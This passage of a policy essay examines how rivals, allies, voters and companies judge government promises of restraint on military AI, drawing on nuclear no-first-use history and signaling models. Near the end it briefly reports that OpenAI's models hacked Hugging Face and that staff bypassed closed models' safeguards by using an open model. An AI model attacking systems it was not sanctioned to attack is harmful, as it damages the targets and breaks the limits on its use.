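A rival that hears a promise of restraint has to judge whether the limit is real and, if so, why the government accepted it. If the government will drop the limit when convenient, the promise is a deception. If the limit is real and the government chose it freely, the promise is a sign of good intent. If the government accepted it only because it lacked the money, technology or public support to go further, the promise is a sign of weakness. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, warns that an opponent who takes conciliation for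 weakness will push harder, on later issues as well as the present one.

A government's position in the AI race probably affects which suspicion it faces. If it is ahead, few will think it too weak to continue, but the rival will wonder whether it is hiding something or buying time. If it is behind, the rival may accept that the limit is real but conclude that the government could not have exceeded it anyway.

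The best evidence on how rivals read such promises comes from *no-first-use* pledges, in which a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries reacted to the pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. They concluded that adversaries believe a pledge only when relations are already fairly good or when the state's military is unable to strike first. In either case the pledge itself adds little, because the adversary already has another reason to feel safe.

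The Soviet pledge of 1982 met neither test. *It's Time for a U.S. No First Use Nuclear Policy*, which supports an American pledge, acknowledges that NATO leaders were very skeptical of the Soviet one. China's pledge is more plausible. In *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Milne and colleagues (2021) note that China has repeated its pledge for over fifty years and keeps most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. Even so, they found that no state's pledge had ever been taken at face value, least of all by its adversaries.

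A government will struggle to show that it is physically unable to break a promise about military AI, because it can copy a model or change its software without moving anything. A promise to keep warheads off missiles is easier to verify, since inspectors can see that a warhead is not on its missile, and putting it there takes time. Limits on large, visible things, such as data centers, are probably easier for a rival to believe than limits on models or software.

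### The ally's two fears

Snyder says allies have two fears. *Abandonment* is the fear that an ally won't help when needed. *Entrapment* is the fear that it will drag its partner into a war the partner doesn't want. Steps that ease one fear tend to increase the other. A firm commitment reassures the partner that it won't be abandoned, but may also make the partner more aggressive, which raises the danger for everyone bound to defend it.

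When a protector limits its own weapons, it mostly affects its allies' fear of abandonment. In *extended deterrence*, a state promises to defend an ally so that a third state won't attack it. The attacker has to believe that the protector would run great risks for someone else's territory, which is hard to believe even when the protector has every option available. Each option the protector gives up leaves the attacker with less to fear. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that American nuclear protection helps allies feel secure without nuclear weapons of their own, so the United States also has to consider that an ally might build them if it stopped feeling secure.

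Allies tend to take a protector's words more seriously than rivals do. Narang and Panda (2021) argue in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* that adversaries look at what America can do with its nuclear weapons, while allies care a great deal about what it says, because their existence may depend on it. If the rival ignores a promise of restraint and the ally believes it, the rival races and the ally hedges, which is the worst combination for the government.

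But some allies fear entrapment more. An ally that trades heavily with the rival, or worries that automated weapons could turn an incident into a war, may welcome an American limit. Whether an ally dislikes a promise therefore depends on its location and politics as well as on the promise's terms.

Snyder writes that a government in a crisis tries to restrain its ally without alienating it and to deter its opponent without provoking it. A vague commitment gives the government more influence over the ally, while a firm one gives it more over the opponent. Mixing the two may work better than simply backing the ally or conciliating the opponent, but it is more likely to be misunderstood. The government also can't tell the two sides very different things, because diplomatic messages leak.

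Before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that Britain's growing ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He did little about it because he feared that conciliating Berlin would lose Britain both partners. Snyder thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had more freedom to conciliate each other, since they depended much less on their allies. The United States is still far stronger than any of its allies, so their displeasure may restrict it less than the displeasure of France and Russia restricted Grey. That freedom shrinks if an ally can make other arrangements, such as building its own nuclear weapons.

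### How an ally's behavior informs a rival

In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany spent nothing to back up this warning, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that Russia could believe the warning because it was unwelcome. A threat can spoil relations and lead the other side to prepare for war, so a state has good reason not to make threats it doesn't mean.

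A rival is glad to hear a promise of restraint, so the promise lacks the credibility of an unwelcome message. But it may be unwelcome to an ally, and *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) shows how a third country's reaction can make a statement believable even when making it carries no penalty in itself. The model has a supporter, a protégé and an adversary, and the last two are in dispute over something worth 1 in total.

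1. The supporter says whether it would fight for the protégé. Saying so costs nothing.
2. The protégé demands a share of the disputed good.
3. The adversary accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the protégé either keeps its present share or fights.
4. If there is a war, the supporter decides whether to join. The winner takes everything.

The supporter wants the protégé to get as much as possible, but it may or may not be willing to fight for it, and only the supporter knows which. Similarly, only the adversary knows whether it is resolute (war would cost it little) or irresolute (war would cost it a lot). The model uses these quantities:

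- q is the protégé's present share.
- p is the protégé's chance of winning a war alone, and pₐ is its chance with the supporter's help.
- cₚ is what a war costs the protégé.
- cₜ is what a war costs a resolute adversary, and Cₜ is the higher cost to an irresolute one.
- cₛ is what joining the war costs a supporter that is willing to fight.
- h is the probability that the adversary is resolute.

Two conditions come first:

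p − cₚ < q < pₐ − cₚ and pₐ + cₜ < 1.

The first assumption is that the protégé prefers fighting with help to keeping its present share, and prefers either to fighting alone, so its behavior depends on whether it expects support. The second is that a resolute adversary would rather fight both countries than give up everything. Otherwise, an offer of support would carry no risk of war.

For illustration, let q = 0.6, p = 0.2, pₐ = 0.7, cₚ = cₜ = 0.05, Cₜ = 0.3, cₛ = 0.2 and h = 0.6. Both conditions hold, since 0.15 < 0.6 < 0.65 and 0.75 < 1.

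Without support, the protégé can't credibly threaten war, so it keeps its 0.6. With support, it can safely demand 0.75, which even a resolute adversary would accept, or it can demand everything, which only an irresolute adversary would accept. Demanding everything is worth 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.79 to the protégé, so it does that, and there is a 60 percent chance of war.

That risk is what makes the supporter's words believable. If it promises support and doesn't mean it, the protégé will probably end up fighting alone, with a 20 percent chance of winning. The supporter's expected payoffs, if the others believe it, are:

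| Supporter | Promises support (pₐ = 0.7) | Offers no support | Promises support (pₐ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to fight | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unwilling to fight | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When pₐ is 0.7, only a willing supporter gains by promising support, so the adversary can believe the promise. If the supporter is stronger and pₐ is 0.85, the protégé can safely demand 0.90, while the bold demand is worth only 0.88, so it makes the safe demand and there is no danger of war. An unwilling supporter would then get 0.90 by bluffing, so the adversary can no longer learn anything from a promise of support. If pₐ rose above 0.95, the second condition would fail as well, because even a resolute adversary would give up everything.

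The signal also depends on how likely the adversary is to be resolute. Trager derives three limits:

- The protégé takes the gamble only if h ≤ (Cₜ − cₜ) / (Cₜ + cₚ), which is 0.71 in the example.
- An unwilling supporter offers no support only if h ≥ (pₐ + Cₜ − q) / (pₐ + Cₜ − p), which is 0.50.
- A willing supporter speaks up only if h ≤ (pₐ + Cₜ − q) / (Cₜ + cₛ), which is 0.80.

So h must lie between 0.50 and 0.71, and 0.6 does. The limit on an unwilling supporter also requires p to be less than q. With p = 0.3, pₐ = 0.6, q = 0.25 and all costs at 0.2, the first two conditions hold, but the supporter would rather see the protégé fight alone than keep its present share, so it would encourage the protégé whether or not it meant to help. In Trager's example, Britain might want the Belgians to resist an invader even without British help, because the invader could go on to attack Britain from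 Belgian soil.

Trager looked for the same reasoning in the records of 1938 and 1939. British officials worried that a pact would encourage "an intransigent attitude" in Poland and Romania and so cause a war. In August 1939, Hitler argued that Britain would not really defend Poland, because the Poles would have been more "cocky" if they had firm British support. He was judging the supporter by the protégé's behavior, as the model predicts, but within weeks Britain declared war on Germany. The records show that leaders reasoned this way and that the method can mislead. When Trager published the model, nobody had yet tested its main predictions statistically.

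Trager's model is about promises to fight, so applying it to promises of restraint is an inference. Only part of it carries over, which is that a rival can learn about a government from how its ally behaves. A government that was only pretending to accept a limit would not want to alarm its ally, so the rival can take the ally's alarm as some evidence that the limit is real, as in the mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described. Trager also found that an adversary can learn what it needs from the protégé's behavior even if it ignores what the supporter tells it.

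If the government secretly promises its ally that nothing will change, the ally will behave as before, and the rival may conclude that the limit is false. If the ally is visibly worried, the rival may believe in the limit but also conclude, as Hitler did about Poland, that the ally is poorly defended. The ally's alarm is evidence that the government will hold back, but it doesn't show whether the government will hold back from aggression or from defending its friends.

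### The debates over no first use

American governments have twice in recent years considered a promise of restraint and consulted their allies about it. Since the early Cold War, the United States has deliberately left unclear when it would use nuclear weapons. In 2016, President Obama considered a no-first-use pledge. According to a column by the Washington Post's Josh Rogin, reprinted in Jewish World Review, Japan, South Korea, France and Britain all objected privately. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, later described a call from the Japanese prime minister's office. The Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying that the objection "had almost everything to do with China".

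The secretaries of state, defense and energy also opposed a no-first-use pledge, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *'No First Use' Nuclear Policy Proposal Assailed by U.S. Cabinet Officials, Allies* (2016). By September, Obama was likely to drop the idea. His advisers had told him it could undermine allies and embolden Russia and China, according to a New York Times report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

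Joe Biden revived the question in 2020 with a slightly different formula, writing that the "sole purpose" of the American arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. This describes what the weapons are for, whereas a no-first-use pledge rules out using them first. Once in office, his administration sent its allies a questionnaire. Sevastopulo's *Allies lobby Biden to prevent shift to 'no first use'* (2021) reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were among those lobbying against a change. DW's *US allies fret Biden may change nuclear policy* (2021) adds that some allies expected Biden to leave the policy alone, but many worried about "sole purpose".

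The allies' answers soon became public. Rogers and McCaul (2021), the senior Republicans on two House committees, wrote to the administration to demand copies and quoted a press report of an "overwhelming negative response" from allies. The month before, Einhorn (2021) had warned in *No First Use of Nuclear Weapons Is Still a Bridge Too Far* that supporters of the pledge faced especially strong obstacles, though he thought Biden could still make progress toward it.

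In October 2022, the administration rejected both formulas. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022), deterring nuclear attack is the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, which leaves room for other roles. The review kept open the option of using them against a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effects. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*, an official said that threats to allies were a particular reason for keeping this option, that the lack of examples of such attacks in the review was deliberate, and that "sole purpose" remained a goal.

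The policy was much more exact about non-nuclear states. The United States promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against those that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The government was precise with countries it could reassure without much harm to its allies, and vague about Russia and China. This resembles the partial disclosure in McLean's model, where a speaker is open about whatever both audiences can accept.

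Critics thought the allies had been given too much weight. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* called the result broad and ambiguous and said Biden had retreated from his earlier position. Former defense secretary William Perry said in 2016 that a no-first-use pledge would only formalize America's long-standing unspoken policy, according to a New York Times extract in Hot Air's *Obama unlikely to vow no first use of nuclear weapons*. Other advocates argued that no president would use a nuclear weapon first with so many other options available.

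If Perry was right, the allies were defending a threat that the United States never meant to carry out. They could still have had good reason to defend it, since even a small chance that the threat was real might deter an attacker.

Chambers and colleagues summarize another reply from advocates, who say that NATO came to rely on the threat of first use when Soviet conventional forces looked stronger, and that the balance now favors the United States. The experts Chambers and colleagues interviewed disagreed. Several compared Japan and South Korea, facing China, to NATO facing the Soviet Union. Much of the dispute therefore depends on who would win a conventional war close to an ally's territory, and the answer could differ between Poland and Japan.

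The study drew on about twenty interviews and on published and classified documents. It concluded that a pledge would probably do more harm than good, because Russia and China would not believe it and the most exposed allies would grow more anxious. Opposition would be firmest in Japan, and stronger in Eastern Europe than in the rest of the continent. Britain and France, whose own nuclear policies are similarly vague, would not want the United States to abandon that vagueness. Washington might have to compensate worried allies, for example with more joint exercises or shared technology.

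Chambers and colleagues warn that Russia and China would doubt the pledge, but also that it could leave room for aggression. These warnings fit together badly, because a rival that doesn't believe the pledge has no reason to feel safer attacking an ally. The second warning makes more sense if the rival is unsure whether to believe the pledge, or if it exploits the quarrel among the allies without believing it. Chambers and colleagues also found that Russia and China don't mainly fear an all-out American nuclear strike, so a pledge would not address their greatest worries even if they trusted it.

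The allies' own predictions remain untested because the United States never made the pledge. Governments may exaggerate their alarm while they can still influence a decision. Chambers and colleagues found little historical evidence that other countries change their stance on acquiring nuclear weapons as a direct result of American policy. That weakens the most frightening prediction, that an ally would respond by building its own bomb. The allies' objections still helped stop two presidents who were sympathetic to the pledge from making it.

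### From nuclear weapons to military AI

This record is only a loose analogy for AI. Allies have had decades to study American nuclear weapons and know roughly what a pledge would take away. With military AI, they may not know what the United States can do or how much their own defense depends on it. This could make them less attached to any particular capability, or more suspicious of any limit.

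The American political declaration on military AI is not binding, so the allies that joined it have not shown how they would react if the United States gave up a capability they relied on.

Domestic politics in allied countries also matter. In a 2021 survey experiment reported in *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition*, Lee, Yang and Son (2025) asked South Koreans to imagine that the United States wanted their country to join the Quad, its security partnership with Japan, India and Australia, and that China threatened economic retaliation. Respondents punished a leader who publicly sided with Washington and then gave in to Beijing. Those who favored the United States were the harshest, while those who favored China tolerated the reversal or rewarded it. Lee and colleagues conclude that allied leaders have reason to hedge before committing and find it hard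 to change course afterward.

If the same holds for AI, an allied leader might hesitate to endorse an American limit that the next president could abandon. Talks between Washington and Beijing, such as those on AI incidents in 2026, could similarly divide the public, with some voters fearing a deal at their country's expense and others welcoming a lower risk of war. The survey did not cover AI, though, and neither it nor the nuclear debates can establish what allies in Tokyo, Seoul or Warsaw think of American limits on military AI. A drafter would have to ask them and allow for the possibility that they shape their answers to influence the decision.

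## What voters, legislators and companies do to the promise

People at home help decide whether a government keeps its promise of restraint. A legislature can refuse to pay for inspectors, a defense ministry can define "autonomous weapon" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, and a company can train the forbidden model in another country. Rivals and allies know this, so they also watch how domestic institutions and companies respond to the promise.

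### What a leader can get accepted at home

Putnam pictures a national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at home. In this *two-level game*, a concession that makes sense at one table may ruin her at the other. She can talk somewhat differently at each, but she can't act differently, because "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't".

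A negotiator's room for maneuver depends on her *win-set*, the set of agreements that would get enough domestic support in a yes-or-no decision. That decision may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate vote that a US treaty needs, but Putnam also counts anything else that people at home must do to carry out the agreement. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the labor unions then withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed. A declaration on AI can fail in the same way because, although it usually needs no vote, it depends on budgets, officials and companies.

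Suppose two governments are negotiating over how many times a year inspectors from country A may visit data centers in country B. A wants more visits than B does. A's legislature would accept 4 or more, and B's ruling party would accept 10 or fewer, so the governments can settle on any number from 4 to 10. If A's legislature insists on at least 8, the range shrinks to 8 to 10, which favors A. A's negotiator can honestly say that she would like to be flexible but that her legislature would reject fewer than 8. If the legislature insists on at least 12, no deal is possible because B's ruling party won't accept more than 10.

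American officials used domestic constraints as leverage in the Panama Canal negotiations when they warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't claim as convincingly that politics at home limits what they can concede.

A small win-set also makes foreign governments doubt that a leader can deliver. Putnam distinguishes breaking a promise by choice from *involuntary defection*, in which a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it accepted at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature. So even if a president proves that he sincerely means to hold back on AI, a rival still has reason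 to doubt that he can get the promise accepted at home.

Jimmy Carter faced this problem before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where America's partners wanted him to stop holding down domestic oil prices. He first sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn, then described his political difficulties at length to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt was convinced that Carter could not lift the controls immediately but could by 1981. Putnam concludes that a negotiator should try to show that a particular deal is certain to pass at home and that a slightly more generous one is not. A president promising restraint in AI could similarly let Chinese officials hear from the senators who would have to fund it.

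A president can also enlarge his win-set by offering favors in return for support. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects to help win their votes for the Panama treaty. Foreign governments can offer favors too, and Putnam stresses that the value of a favor depends on whom it persuades. If China wanted an American limit on AI to survive in Congress, a small trade concession that helped an undecided senator's state would do more than a large one for industries that already supported the limit.

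Disagreement at home sometimes helps a leader reach an agreement abroad. Suppose 45 percent of legislators want a limit on autonomous weapons but would rather have no agreement than a limit on large civilian models. Another 45 percent have the opposite preferences, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either limit. Each limit then has 55 percent support against no agreement, so the leader can offer a foreign government either one. If 90 percent wanted only the weapons limit, she could offer only that. The percentages come from Putnam, who contrasts such cases with disputes in which people at home want the same thing and differ only over how much to risk to get it. In those disputes, division between hawks and doves makes agreement harder.

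### How foreign replies change opinion at home

The reactions of other countries can also shift the domestic balance, an effect Putnam calls *reverberation*. At Bonn, Schmidt agreed to a stimulus equal to 1 percent of German national output. He acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favored the policy and was letting himself be pushed into it. Some American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder about its oil imports. In each country, foreign pressure strengthened a minority that already wanted the change, and the governments later kept virtually all their pledges.

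Foreign pressure can backfire, however, especially if the public sees the country applying it as an adversary. Japanese praise for an American limit on AI might help a president win support for it in Congress, while Chinese praise might cause it to fail. Putnam expected foreign persuasion to work better between countries with close ties, and better on economic questions than on military ones, so Beijing is poorly placed to persuade American voters to accept restraint. A drafter has to consider both what each foreign government will do and how its reply will sound at home.

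### Promises that leave both sides stuck

A leader can shrink her own win-set, the range of deals she could get approved at home, by making a public demand, because retreating from it would embarrass her. In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed that such commitments give a negotiator leverage when backing down would hurt her politically. But if backing down would hurt both negotiators to a similar degree, both make high demands and both end up worse off.

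Suppose two governments are dividing gains worth 10. If neither makes a public vow, they get 5 each. If only one vows to get 7, the other gives way and gets 3. If both vow to get 7, at least one must fail. If they then settle for 5 each, and each leader suffers a political penalty worth 1 for falling short, each ends up with 4.

| | B stays silent | B vows to get 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 7 |
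| A vows to get 7 | A 7, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

Each side gains by making the vow whatever the other does, so both make it, although both would be better off if neither did. Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

An American president might tell voters that he will never accept a limit on AI that leaves China ahead, while China's leader tells his party that he will never accept one that preserves an American lead. Almost any real limit would embarrass one of them. Neither could quietly soften his promise for the other's sake, because allies and companies would have heard it too and might have planned around it.

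A promise to hold back probably binds a leader less than a vow to stay ahead because, as Yoder noted, voters punish broken assurances less reliably. So if a president declares that his country will limit its military AI and also remain the world leader in it, a rival has good reason to believe the second pledge more than the first.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose candidates by what they expect from them in future. Under those conditions, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases may accept worse deals than doves would. This complicates the common assumption that a hawk is the best person to promise restraint because nobody will suspect him of weakness.

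### What the opposition's reaction reveals

In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin shortly after the Republicans nominated Thomas Dewey to run against President Truman. Truman's administration repeatedly sent the under-secretary of state to Dewey's senior advisers to make sure Dewey endorsed its handling of the crisis. Dewey commanded no troops, and his statements were cheap talk. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) explains why his words could still have influenced Moscow.

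In Ramsay's model, an opposition party knows how competent the government is, and therefore how much a war would harm the country under that government. The opposition publicly endorses the government or declines to. A foreign rival then offers the country a share of what they are disputing, and the government accepts the offer or fights. Finally, voters choose between the government and the opposition.

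Voters would learn nothing from an opposition that only they could hear, because it would criticize every government to win votes. The rival would also learn nothing if it were the only listener, because the opposition would endorse every government to get a better offer from the rival, which offers more to a government it thinks would fight well. When both are listening, an opposition that cares about the country as well as about winning office may endorse competent governments and criticize the rest. This is Farrell and Gibbons's mutual discipline, with the opposition as the speaker. In one of Ramsay's numerical examples, the opposition endorses only the most competent 18 percent of governments, and the rival offers those governments 33 percent of the prize and the others 18 percent.

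The reasoning carries over to a promise of restraint if the opposition knows, perhaps from classified briefings, whether the government will keep its limit. Suppose the limit is real. If the opposition confirms this, the country gains 3 because the rival holds back, but the opposition loses 1 in votes because the government gets the credit. Now suppose the limit is a sham. If the opposition exposes it, the country loses 1 because the rival races, but the opposition gains 2 in votes. Let β be the weight that the opposition gives to the country's gains and 1 − β the weight it gives to votes. It will tell the truth in both cases if

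3β − (1 − β) ≥ 0 and 2(1 − β) − β ≥ 0,

which means that β must lie between 0.25 and about 0.67. An opposition that cares only about votes would call every limit a sham, and one that cares only about the country's gains would vouch for every limit. Ramsay found the same pattern in his own model, where the opposition's words carry information only if its motives are sufficiently mixed.

Elections also make a leader harder to satisfy. In Ramsay's model, p is the country's chance of winning a war and tᵢ is what the war would cost under the present leader. A leader who doesn't face voters accepts any share of at least p − tᵢ, which is what fighting would be worth. But if an elected leader accepts a small share, voters infer that he would have managed a war badly. He therefore accepts a share x only if

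x ≥ p − tᵢ + ((1 − α) / α)(πₐ − πᵣ).

Here α is the weight he gives to the foreign outcome rather than to re-election. The voters' estimate of how much a war would cost under him is πₐ if he accepts the offer and πᵣ if he rejects it. For example, if p = 0.5, tᵢ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and πₐ − πᵣ = 0.1, the smallest share he will accept rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A leader who announces a limit on AI may run a similar risk, since voters could conclude that he expected to lose the race.

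Ramsay illustrates his argument with the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the canal, Britain's Labour opposition attacked Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the dispute. Cairo Radio rebroadcast Labour members' speeches, Egyptian diplomats quoted the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, at the United Nations, and Nasser became more stubborn and more relaxed. The share of Britons who thought the government was handling the crisis well fell from 43.5 percent in early August to 25 percent little more than a month later.

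The case doesn't fit the model perfectly. Labour had a strong pacifist wing, so its criticism reflected its own preferences as well as its opinion of Eden's competence. Ramsay thinks, however, that the two parties were closer on policy than they appeared. Gaitskell later complained that the Americans had underestimated how firmly his country felt about the canal. Foreign governments can easily read too much into a quarrel between parties.

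Criticism from the opposition can make a promise of restraint more believable. If opposition leaders complain that a limit will seriously hamper the armed forces, they give Beijing evidence that the limit is real. They also signal that they might abandon it if they win the next election. An endorsement from both parties would be better evidence that the limit will last.

Slantchev (2004), in *The Watchful Eye*, considers the discipline in Ramsay's model rather limited. His own model has no foreign audience. Citizens hear from a government and an opposition that both care mainly about office, and they seldom learn enough from the two to punish bad policy, whether they live in a democracy or an autocracy. A free press can partly make up for this, even if it is sometimes wrong or biased. The lack of information is a serious problem with military AI, because voters can't see whether a weapon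 waits for a human order. Unless journalists, inspectors or outside testers can find out, voters won't know when to punish the government, and a rival has no reason to rely on them to enforce the promise.

In *It Takes Two* (2004), Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin identified a further limit on the value of public debate. A democratic leader has to explain herself to her own public, and foreign governments can listen. In their model, two democracies are the most likely to settle a dispute peacefully, but a democracy and an autocracy are not necessarily more likely to do so than two autocracies. American openness may therefore do little by itself to calm the competition with China over AI.

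### Words meant for voters

A rival may dismiss whatever a leader says to please a crowd at home, and American officials gave Beijing good reason to do so in September 2026. Roytburg reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, in the same week his Treasury secretary proposed the incident channel to China. Anyone who took the speech literally would not have expected that proposal. But officials who learn to ignore a leader's public hostility will probably ignore his public promises too.

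A promise of restraint made to voters can be credible abroad because voters can punish a leader who breaks it. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, sets out three conditions under which domestic punishment makes a leader's threats believable abroad. Some group at home must be able and willing to punish the leader, it must think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that punishment is possible. A pledge of restraint in a speech that the audience soon forgets does not meet these conditions. They are easier to meet if legislators have publicly staked their own reputations on the limit and can hold hearings when the government breaks it.

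Weeks also found that democracies have no significant advantage over most autocracies in signaling resolve. Many autocrats depend on people who can remove them. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 with the cooperation of the secret police, which he did not control, and Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. The exceptions include leaders who personally control the security services and appointments, as well as unstable autocracies and new democracies, where outsiders can't tell whether punishment is likely. So a Chinese promise about AI could be credible even though China's leader faces no competitive election. American officials would have to judge whether senior party figures could punish him for breaking it, and whether they would want to.

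A leader can also choose how much attention to draw to a promise at home. *Untying Hands After Public Threats* models leaders who make a threat more or less prominent to show an adversary how determined their public is. If a leader promises restraint in a televised address, voters are more likely to notice a later breach than if the promise is a paragraph in a defense policy document, and the rival can see which the leader chose.

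### Companies that hear the promise

In AI, companies control much of what Putnam calls ratification. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that because private firms are leading the advance of AI, their commercial incentives will strongly affect which capabilities develop and how they spread. A government that promises restraint is therefore also predicting what companies will find profitable.

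Suppose a government promises that nobody in its territory will train models above a certain size. A company is considering a data center that would pay off only with larger models. It would gain 5 if the government dropped the limit and lose 3 if the limit lasted, so it builds if it thinks the limit has less than a 62.5 percent chance of lasting. Once the data center is built, its owners, lenders and workers have a reason to want the limit gone, which makes the limit less likely to last. A rival can watch the construction, perhaps by satellite. If companies spend heavily on sites that would lose money under the limit, they expect the government to break its promise. The promise becomes more believable if they cancel their orders.

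Researchers who want to build the most capable systems might also leave for a country without a limit, and if they went to the rival, the promise would strengthen the state it was meant to reassure. Others might be more willing to work for a company or the government if they trusted it to keep its systems out of certain weapons. A drafter can ask companies which effect they expect, but companies have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of departures.

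Lobbying is likely to be lopsided. Putnam observes that when the costs or benefits of an agreement fall on a few groups, those groups have special influence over whether it survives. A limit on the largest models would cost a handful of companies a great deal, while the benefit of a slower race would be spread thinly over everyone else. But a company that already works within the limit may welcome a rule that slows its competitors.

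Companies can also lobby in more than one country. Putnam mentions mining negotiations in which the same multinational privately advised both its home government and the host government. An AI company that dislikes an American limit could warn an ally that the limit will delay a data center the ally wants, and Washington would then hear the company's objection again from the ally's foreign minister. An ally's complaint is therefore not always independent evidence of what the ally fears.

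### Companies that speak for themselves

Governments also listen to what companies say and watch what they release, but even a costly signal can fail if its audience misses it or if something else attracts more attention. CSET's report on costly signals includes a case study on the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The AI company Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The delay was a costly signal of caution because Anthropic gave up possible revenue, but the company explained its reasons in the middle of a long document and hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of its model GPT-4, but its hurried launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had attracted far more attention.

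According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page account in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model could attack computer systems. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar models. In June, the company announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

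A foreign government could reasonably take this as evidence that an American company will accept a commercial loss for safety. The episode might reassure it less about its own security, because the company still built the model and chose who could use it first. A rival mostly cares whether the company withholds a capability from the company's own government, which is a different kind of restraint from withholding it from the public.

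On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted to begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

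Others in the same chamber disagreed. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which distributes *open models*, which users can download and run themselves. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Delangue told the council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the safeguards blocked them, so they fought off the attack with an open Chinese model. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Pakistan's representative warned that states must not use safety measures to deny others the technology. Roytburg also names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as an American executive who did not support the proposals.

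Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet rules requiring extensive testing and verification, the kind Amodei and Altman wanted. So a foreign official could suspect the two men of trying to shut out competitors. Altman's remark about slowing down is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it undercuts the industry's usual argument that companies are trapped in a race. But it was still a promise that nobody present could enforce.

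The testimony showed that two of the companies best able to obstruct a limit were asking for one. This mattered for the American win-set, because a president who changed his mind might meet less resistance from industry than Beijing had assumed. He would still meet some, since Delangue and Zuckerberg disagreed. The testimony did not make an American promise of restraint more believable, because the president was publicly rejecting such rules that week.

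### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an Atlas Daily news digest that cites reporting by Axios, summarizes the events. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Around the same time, Anthropic loosened its safety pledge and said it would race its competitors rather than delay risky AI.

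A foreign official who had heard American assurances about human control of weapons could interpret the dispute in two ways. The department may have wanted the freedom to use Claude in weapons that act without a human decision, which would make the assurances doubtful. Or it may have objected to any supplier restricting the armed forces, even from things they have no intention of doing, in which case the official could learn little about its plans from the dispute. The outline of events fits both interpretations, and a suspicious rival will probably choose the first.

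Anthropic's refusal didn't keep advanced AI out of classified work, because a competitor was ready to supply it. A rival state would therefore be unwise to treat one company's terms of use as a limit on American power. Those terms could still have made an official promise more credible. If a supplier had written the same limits into its contract, it would have had grounds to object to a breach, and foreign governments might have learned of the breach from the dispute. The department made that kind of evidence less likely by penalizing the company that insisted on limits.

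Other suppliers will have noticed the penalty. If a company believes it could lose government business by contradicting an official promise, it has reason to endorse the promise or keep quiet, whatever it knows. Foreign governments can then learn very little from its endorsement, much as they would learn little from an opposition's praise if criticism were illegal.

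## Which promises about AI each audience can accept

Some promises cost an ally or an AI company much less than others, so a drafter can avoid part of the multiple-audience problem by choosing carefully what to promise. Governments and their critics keep returning to four candidates:

- Humans will control any decision to launch nuclear weapons.
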